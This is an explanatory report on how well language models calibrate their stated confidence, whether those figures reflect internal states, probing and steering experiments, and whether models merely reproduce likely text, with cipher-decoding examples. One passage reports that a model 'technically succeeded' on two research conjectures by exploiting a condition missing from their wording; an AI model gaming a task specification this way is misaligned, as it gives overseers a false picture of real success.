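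A later OpenAI model was less well calibrated on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in answers to questions that required finding evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models of 2026, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its ratings were between 90 and 100, so they were little help in identifying wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The tasks are too different to show that OpenAI's models became less calibrated between the two versions.

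### Predicting success on unsolved problems

A model can also state a probability before it has an answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tried this with research mathematics, which has no answer key to memorise. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, all in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model gave a probability for each conjecture, and copies of it then worked on them until 1 September.

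The researchers removed 13 conjectures because someone had already settled them or the statement was faulty. The model had technically succeeded on two of these by exploiting a condition missing from the written question. It settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean. The model's probabilities added up to about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
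|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant forecast of 10.3%, the actual success rate, would have scored about 0.09. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, while 17 picked at random would have yielded fewer than two successes on average.

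Part of the overconfidence comes from the selection. If a model's estimates contain errors in both directions and we keep only the high ones, we keep more overestimates than underestimates. Because it includes only high estimates, the study also doesn't show how the model would do on conjectures to which it gave 20%. Several of the nine successes used the same idea, so they amount to fewer than nine independent results. But a gap of 51 points on problems the model itself chose is hard to attribute to selection alone. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

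Forecasts of world events show that models can do much better with explicit probabilities. Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

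This evidence comes from teams, and combining several forecasts usually cancels some of their errors, so it doesn't show that one reply from one model is as good. Forecast scores also partly reflect how well a team finds relevant news. Still, a team whose probabilities were as inflated as those for the conjectures could not have tied with professionals. The models seem to have more trouble judging their own work than handling probabilities.

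### When the wording changes

Confidence in an answer should stay the same if only the wording of the question changes, but it should usually change if the model gives a different answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence largely stays the same when the question is reworded, but that it doesn't usually change when the answer does.

The researchers asked for answers using ten prompts with the same meaning, such as "answer the question with minimal words" and "provide an answer for the question without explanation". When the answer stayed the same, stated confidence typically varied by only 1.4 percentage points across these prompts. It varied by 8.7 points when they instead reworded the request for confidence, for example by asking for "certainty", a number from 0 to 10, or a phrase such as "highly likely".

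A related method is to ask the model whether its proposed answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as a measure of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the method's usefulness varied with the task, the model family and the prompt's wording. Wording had the clearest effect on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

To test the second requirement, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared confidence in the largest and smallest groups. After they allowed for variation within the largest group, stated confidence differed by an average of about 6 points between the two groups, and the probability of "True" differed by about 23 points.

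When asked for the genre of *Amen*, an American situation comedy, a Mistral model gave answers that included R&B, gospel, drama, reggae and rap rock. It stated 95% confidence in each of the first four and 85% in the last. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the model also gave the others.

Stated confidence can be steady without being informative. A model that always gives 95% confidence will pass any test of whether rewording changes its confidence. A method with low sensitivity to the answer can even score well on the usual measures, as a simulation in the paper shows. The simulated method estimates how hard each question is and ignores the answer. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, this method is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83, because correct answers are more common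 on easy questions. But it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence when they answer the same question, so it can't help a user choose between them.

A large difference in stated confidence between two answers doesn't necessarily mean the model favors the correct one either. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, a Llama model stated 100% confidence in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% in the right one, "concave". The sensitivity measure gave this case a perfect score because it doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

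### Rewarding an honest figure

Ordinary training for right answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then "Canberra, 60%" and "Canberra, 100%" earn the same. A method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

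Here *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 90% scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.45. A stated confidence of 70% scores 0.91 or −0.49, for an average of 0.49. At 100%, the average is 0.40.

In general, an answer with a probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of

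q² − (c − q)²

As with the Brier score, the best policy is to state *q*. The first term grows with *q*, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer just because it can state its confidence in that answer more accurately. For example, giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn nothing.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2c − c² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones. This is the same formula, since 1 − (1 − c)² equals 2c − c². On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

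The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, which is better than the score of about 0.23 it would have got by saying "36%" every time. It still made nearly as many mistakes as before, but a reader could now recognise many of them by their low confidence.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning in the middle of its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A program can then look up the doubtful fact before the model answers. A right answer earned 5 points without a warning and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earned −2 without a warning and 0 with one. The share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, though some of this gain may come from better formatting, since the untrained model often failed to finish with a clearly marked answer.

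### Why the reward isn't enough

A model can learn only from the confidence figures that it tries during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models gave a figure below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even when many of those replies were wrong. The strength of the push towards or away from a particular figure is

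push = probability of stating the figure × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the best confidence for a hard question is 30%, but the model states it only once in 1,000 replies, RLCR barely reinforces it. Training then tends to move the model among the few high confidence values it already uses. That can lower the average error in stated confidence while leaving right and wrong answers almost as hard to tell apart by confidence as before.

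Wang and colleagues added a preparatory stage called CalibSFT. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program gives each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, and the average target is still 0.6. The program then selects equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model sees low targets as often as high ones. The model learns the confidence targets from all the selected examples, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers.

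The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They then tested it on other mathematics problems and on material unlike its training, mostly general-knowledge questions and reading passages:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
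| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Both methods improved calibration everywhere, and neither reduced accuracy compared with the ordinary reward. But calibration error remained about twice as large on unfamiliar material as on mathematics. Although training with RLCR alone made the model's stated confidences informative in mathematics, their Brier score on unfamiliar material was 0.31. That is worse than the score of about 0.25 the model would have got by always stating 44% confidence, which was roughly its accuracy there.

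CalibSFT lowered the Brier score on unfamiliar material to 0.23, only slightly better than giving every answer the same confidence. With CalibSFT but without the later reinforcement learning, AUROC on that material fell from 0.66 to 0.61, although calibration error improved. The model became less confident overall without getting better at identifying its mistakes.

These models are small, and developers of leading models can train on a far wider range of questions. That should reduce the problem, because more of what users ask will resemble the training questions. It can't eliminate the problem, because the reward can only be computed for questions with known answers, and people often consult a model when they don't have an answer.

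### What readers infer from the tone

Most replies don't state a percentage for confidence, and readers judge them by how they sound. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities did.

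Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the extra length didn't make it more likely to be right. So if a model guesses a composer's year of birth and adds three sentences about Norwegian musical life, readers may find the guess more convincing.

The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's estimates of the model's accuracy moved closer to its actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement depended on choosing the phrase according to a signal that predicted errors. If a model put "I am not sure" in front of every answer, readers would trust all its answers less and still wouldn't know which ones to check.

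## Whether a confidence figure reports a state of the model

Suppose a model gives many answers in the form "Canberra, 70%", and 70% of them are right. Something inside the model may track how likely each answer is to be right, and the figure may report it. Or the model may have learned how careful people write, including which subjects they hedge about. Keeling and Street quote an earlier paper's remark that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A calibration test can't distinguish these cases, because it only compares the stated figures with how often the answers are right.

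If the figure reports a state of the model, that state would be a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition. Credences help explain what people do. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain is more likely to take an umbrella than someone with a credence of 0.05.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers often write that a model is "75% confident" of something, and Keeling and Street's first claim is that these researchers mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence about films and capital cities, not only about the next token, which counts against reading the phrase as shorthand for a token's probability. The figure might instead be just a useful number that engineers have got the model to produce. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers say they want honest models, and a model can misreport its confidence only if it has some. This reply is the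 weakest step in their argument, because people can hope for honest models and still use "confidence" loosely for whatever they measured. Someone who uses agreement among repeated answers to filter out errors, for example, doesn't need a view about the model's mind.

The second claim is that language models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that this is unproven. Keeling and Street set aside what models write about their own confidence, since a system trained to mimic human writing might produce such statements with or without credences. They consider instead whether credences are the best explanation of what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated place by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has credences about what is where. This inference works only if credences explain the ability better than learned patterns of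 language do, and Keeling and Street think nobody has shown that. Researchers can also use a model's internal states to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but the information in those states might not function as a belief or come in degrees.

Their third claim is that current measurements may miss credences even if models have them. Stated confidence is sampled randomly, so the same model may write 95% on one run and 80% on the next. How often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly depends on the decoder's settings. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities removes that distortion but doesn't explain why an answer's frequency should match a credence.

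Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they can be converted into a credence in several ways. Suppose someone asks a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its first token has these invented probabilities: "Yes" 0.55, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.08. If we count only "Yes", the credence is 0.55. Adding "Sure", which means the same, makes it 0.60. Dividing by the total for yes and no answers makes it 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. All three calculations ignore "Probably", which is relevant, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing that word with the doubt it expresses. Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities.

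The objection about random draws is weaker than the others, because a thermometer with a small random error still measures temperature. Keeling and Street accept that many stated figures together could indicate a credence, for example if nearly all fall between 93% and 97%, but then a single figure will usually fall in that range too. Their better objection is that nobody had identified a mechanism linking an internal state to the figure. Researchers have since begun to look for one in experiments.

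### "The answer is more text"

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, reject the idea that stated confidence reports anything. If you ask a model how confident it is, they write, "the answer is more text". In their view, a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they do. (They recommend models trained directly on numerical records, which their own company builds.)

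A confidence figure made of tokens may still depend on a state of the model, just as the digits on a bank statement are only ink but depend on the balance. The claim about training also doesn't fit models trained with calibration rewards, because those rewards depend on whether the model's own answers were right.

In a related argument, Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged caution with words such as "knows" and "believes", and argued that a language model by itself has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict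 text.

Shanahan later wrote, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he never meant to deny that models could have beliefs. His concern is how people use the word "belief", which he says applies most naturally to creatures that can find things out. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, they can go and look, then change their answer. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this, but Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain images, web search, the ability to run code, or a robot body. By that standard, "belief" fits an assistant that looks up a mountain's height and corrects itself better than it fits a base model, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant's "70%" reports a state of the model.

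### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking inside the model for a state that does the work of a belief. They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should get right, the state usually marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: the state roughly obeys logic and probability theory, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
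- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model's output depends on the state in the way that behaviour depends on belief.

Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's internal states, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show by itself that it has found one. One probe distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had found something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. True sentences also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online, and a probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth could still pass many tests of coherence.

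Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and observing the output. If they push a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. The known-name features in small Gemma models pass a simple version of this test, since turning them up made a model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

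The evidence on uniformity is less encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the direction that separated true from false sentences differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They regard this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth, and think better methods might find a more complicated one.

Even if a model has a state that meets all four conditions, the confidence figure it writes may not depend on that state, so we also need to know whether it does.

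### An accuracy signal that the stated figure mostly misses

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this connection in three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used one prompt to get only an answer and another to get only the model's stated confidence that it could answer correctly. They trained one probe to predict, from the internal state at the end of the first prompt, how often the model would answer correctly in 50 attempts. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence from the state at the end of the second prompt. On new questions, the probes for Qwen's base model explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

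Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine measures how closely two directions, *a* and *b*, line up:

cosine = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, it is 0.71. For Qwen's accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Moving a state along one direction therefore barely changes its position along the other.

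A low cosine alone is weak evidence that two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine only about 0.02 from zero. In a stricter test, Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted stated confidence, and the model's internal states still predicted accuracy 72% to 96% as well as before. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the states predicted stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. This is much better evidence that the model made little use of the accuracy signal when stating its confidence.

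The accuracy and confidence signals may conflict when a model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. Miao and Ungar also measured the two directions by subtracting the average state for low figures from the average state for high ones. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions rose to 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. In an ordinary chat, people usually ask for both in one reply.

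They then tried to correct the stated figure by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the internal state while the model writes. To find the direction, they asked the same questions with different notes about how confident to be, and compared the states behind high and low figures. Steering Mistral on mathematics problems moved its average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. For each question, a program took the accuracy probe's prediction as a target and chose the amount of steering that would normally produce that figure. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration errors were:

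| Model | Without steering | With steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar call this a four- to sevenfold improvement, although their own figures range more widely. They conclude that the models have the information but fail to report it. The experiment does show that the models have it, but the steered figure isn't really the model's report, because an outside program, trained on marked answers, read the signal and chose the figure. Displaying the probe's prediction would presumably have worked about as well. The steering direction may also partly reflect obedience to instructions to sound cautious, since such instructions produced it.

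### A state stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between an internal state and the stated figure. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, and had it rate its confidence in answers it had already given to trivia questions. They focused on the internal state at the line break right after the answer. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, this state can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later.

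In one experiment, the researchers copied the line-break state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second rating fell, although its question and answer were unchanged. In another experiment, blocking the direct flow of information from the question and answer to the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the flow from the line break to the rating changed up to about 21%. So the model seems to store an assessment as it finishes the answer and use it later for the rating. The stored state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities.

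These results are evidence against the view that the figure only imitates how people write. They don't contradict the findings of Miao and Ungar, who used smaller models and read the accuracy signal before the model had answered. A figure can report an internal state that predicts accuracy only moderately well. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the assessment the model reported was slightly less informative than probabilities it had already computed.

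Evidence also suggests that such a state affects what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma's confidence in an answer predicted whether it would abstain when it had the option. Gemma tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. The use condition requires this kind of connection between confidence and behavior.

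### Do the figures obey probability theory?

Researchers can test coherence without an answer key. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 50%, when exactly one of them must be right. Someone betting on those figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is Canberra, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on Sydney. They would spend $1.10 and get back exactly $1.

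Probability theory also specifies how confidence should change with new evidence, through Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the evidence if the answer is right

Suppose a model gives Canberra a 60% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 40%, then reads a clue that would turn up 90% of the time if Canberra were the capital and 30% of the time if Sydney were. Multiplying each city's probability by the clue's gives 0.54 and 0.12, so Canberra's probability should rise to 0.54/0.66, or about 82%. If the model read an irrelevant sentence instead, Canberra's probability should stay at 60%.

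Older models often failed this test. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of evidence. Good evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 85% to 94%, as it should. But unrelated passages lowered it from 85% to 71%, and lowered GPT-4o's from 93% to 86%. Part of the drop may be justified, because the unrelated passages also led the models to give more wrong answers.

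*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models came closer to following Bayes' rule. Another test of coherence is whether confidence stays the same on average as new evidence arrives. If the next piece of evidence could move a 60% figure to either 80% or 40%, the two moves should be equally likely. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models failed a test of this kind.

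Filbry and colleagues found that models still generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Their main test used invented classes of protein, so the models couldn't recall the answers. Modern reasoning models computed the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close in cases with no exact formula. This is weak evidence that the models have credences, because the prompt supplied the starting probabilities, and a person can apply Bayes' rule to numbers they don't believe.

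Decisions are more revealing than calculations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to each model about every case, for example a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked whether to test the patient, or whether to take a bet at certain odds. From some of the replies, the researchers inferred a single number for each case, and then used it to predict the other replies with the formula

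log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the inferred number

where *a* and *b* are constants for each prompt. For the most capable models, these predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, while weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that the models stated were fairly good measures of the inferred number, especially in the most capable models.

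This method avoids Keeling and Street's difficulty in choosing which output should count as the credence, because it combines many outputs. But it finds a pattern in behaviour, whereas they were asking about an inner state that causes the behaviour. The number also concerns a fact about the world, such as whether the patient is ill. A model could be consistent about such facts and still judge its own answers badly.

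### Two models with the same calibration

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions about when railway stations opened, and each gets 60 right. The first bases its confidence on an internal signal of how firmly it has stored each date. It states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. The second uses a table of how hard each type of question is, which gives 60% for station dates, so it states 60% every time.

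Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the first model's figures separate good answers from bad ones. A more detailed table, with entries for small towns and branch lines, would reduce that advantage. If the table were so detailed that both models stated the same figure on every question in the test, no score based on those answers could distinguish them.

Suppose one model's confidence figure reflects its internal state, and another's comes from a table organized by question type. We could tell them apart by training both on a document that gives the opening date of one obscure station. The first model's confidence on that question should rise, while the second's will stay the same until someone updates the table. We could also make the decoder pick an unlikely date. The first model's confidence should then fall, while the second's will stay the same because the question is still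 of the same type. Real models have looked more like the second in this respect, with stated confidence differing by only about 6 points between a model's most common and rarest answers.

Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's confidence ratings by transplanting its internal states. A model that only looked up "hard question" in a table would also have to store the result somewhere, and transplanting that result would change the rating too, so this experiment is less decisive than it seems. They found better evidence by blocking the line break's access to the answer. This changed about 20% of ratings, which suggests that the stored state depends on the answer as well as the question.

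*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a further test, that an introspective model should report on its own state better than another model can with the same outside information. Any model could base a confidence figure on the known difficulty of a question, but only the model giving the answer has direct access to its own signal.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a version of this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states or another model's. Overall, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models agreed in their successes and failures on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's states could help predict whether another would answer correctly. On factual questions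 where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best probe using another model's states and a perfect score. In mathematics, they gave no advantage even on questions where the models differed in this way. This makes sense if all models find the same problems difficult but remember different facts.

Other studies have found little self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were no better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting other models'. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted those models' behaviour from the same records. Much of what a model can report about its reliability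 therefore seems to be the kind of information that a record of its past behaviour contains, plus a small signal of its own about facts. Most of these tests used small or older models, and the probes measured what information was available rather than what the models stated.

The choice between the two imagined models makes no difference to someone whose questions resemble those in the test, as long as both give the same figures, but it matters when the model or the questions change. After an update that adds a railway archive, the first model's confidence should rise along with its accuracy, while the second will be underconfident until someone measures its success rates again. The choice also matters to anyone who wants an honest report, because the second model's 60% describes a type of question, not the particular answer. But both models would state high confidence in a falsehood they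 had learned thoroughly, such as the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere, the first because its signal is strong and the second because questions about mountain heights are easy for it.

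## Whether "probability machine" describes the models' reliability and limits

People who call a language model a "probability machine" usually mean more than that it computes probabilities. They are also making a point about what it can be trusted to do. The phrase can stand for three claims of very different strength:

- Models output probabilities. This is true by construction, since the network ends every step with a probability for each token.
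- Models' errors follow the probability of text. A model should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, or when the task is rare in its training text. Experiments can test this.
- Models can do no more than repeat likely text. This is a claim about limits, and one clear counterexample would refute it.

Someone who accepts the claim about outputs can easily slide into the claim about limits, because the same phrase covers both.

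### Why a cipher is a good test

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding it only requires counting each letter back 13 places, so a person who can do that can decode nonsense as accurately as a sensible message. If a model does much worse on the nonsense, the probability of the text must be affecting its accuracy.

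In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used ciphers and other simple tasks in this way. Autoregression here means predicting each token from the ones before it. They reason that what a system developed to do still affects how it behaves. For example, the human body plan comes from animals that walked on four legs, which helps explain why people get backache. Similarly, a language model developed by predicting internet text, so it should show traces of that even when someone uses it for something else.

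Bayes' rule makes the prediction more exact:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how probable that output is as a piece of text. Only one message fits a given rot-13 text, so the first factor should be enough to determine the answer. But a network's estimate of the fit is never perfect, and if several messages seem to fit, the second factor gives the more probable one an advantage.

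One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which makes a far more ordinary sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that "chanted" fits the coded letters 10 times better than "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more probable in that sentence. The odds then favour the wrong word by 10 to 1. If the model read the letters more accurately, so that "chanted" fitted 1,000 times better, the odds would favour the right word by 10 to 1, even with an equally strong preference for ordinary text.

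If the model can hardly decode the cipher, every message fits about equally badly, and the second factor determines its answer. This may be why GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with the unusual shift of 10, as "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow.

### GPT-4 on common and rare answers

McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks. To vary the probability of the answer, they used ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To vary how common the task was, they compared pairs of tasks that are equally complicated. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

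| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the message | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Popularity of the variant | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who had learned the general method wouldn't show this pattern. GPT-4 was also much better at computing (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy was more closely related to how often the number appears in text than to how large the number is. Several of the models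 did best when the count was a multiple of ten.

Because scrambled sentences might simply be harder for a model to read, the researchers also varied the probability of the input. On most tasks, this made little or no difference. The clear exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, where models did better on names that were more probable as text. That makes sense, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name.

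The evidence that errors follow the probability of text is therefore good, at least for these models. McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks are harder than others, not that a model can't do them, and they expected better prompts and the ability to run code to raise the scores. They also point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely answers, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

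### The same tendency in a reasoning model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats part of the study on o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. It did nearly as well on improbable messages as GPT-4 had done on probable ones, but it was still less accurate on improbable messages than on probable ones.

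The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. On the rare task of forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, o1 was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. The difference in accuracy came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On a cipher with a shift of 12, it matched its rot-13 score for ordinary messages but scored lower for less probable ones.

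High scores can therefore hide the influence of probability. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways this influence might survive in a reasoning model. The model still generates its chain of thought token by token, with the usual bias towards likely text. It may also be biased towards lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. For example, it might decode "chanted" correctly and then "correct" it because the sentence looks odd.

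The o1 model is more than two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models decode rot-13. The study's comparison is still useful because it shows that a large change in training can raise accuracy everywhere without changing the order of difficulty.

### Ciphers that nobody had solved

In September 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra a single prompt and an image of a coded letter from 1809, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, had sent it on Napoleon's orders to a French general on the Adriatic coast. The only complete public image was a poor scan in a French journal from 1969. The model transcribed the symbols, analysed the cipher, wrote programs and compared the results with historical records in about six hours, according to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6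 Astra用6小时解开* (2026). The letter lists the positions of French and allied troops.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, checked the solution. AI has solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), though he expects some to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data about them.

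Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved two puzzles by Sir Thomas Urquhart, a seventeenth-century Scottish Royalist. The longer one is a series of 285 numbers in his 1652 book *The Jewel*. Each number gives the position of a word on the corresponding page, and the first letter of that word is the next letter of the message. For example, if the tenth number were 7, the tenth letter would be the first letter of the seventh word on page 10. The model recovered all but nine letters. The shorter puzzle has 64 numbers and works in a similar way, with paragraphs instead of pages. Its solution is a rhyming couplet with 32 letters in each line.

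Nobody had published these solutions, so the models can't have copied them. The claim that a model can only repeat likely text is therefore false in its plain sense. The models also had to discover the rule first, which is more than applying a familiar method to a new message, as in decoding rot-13.

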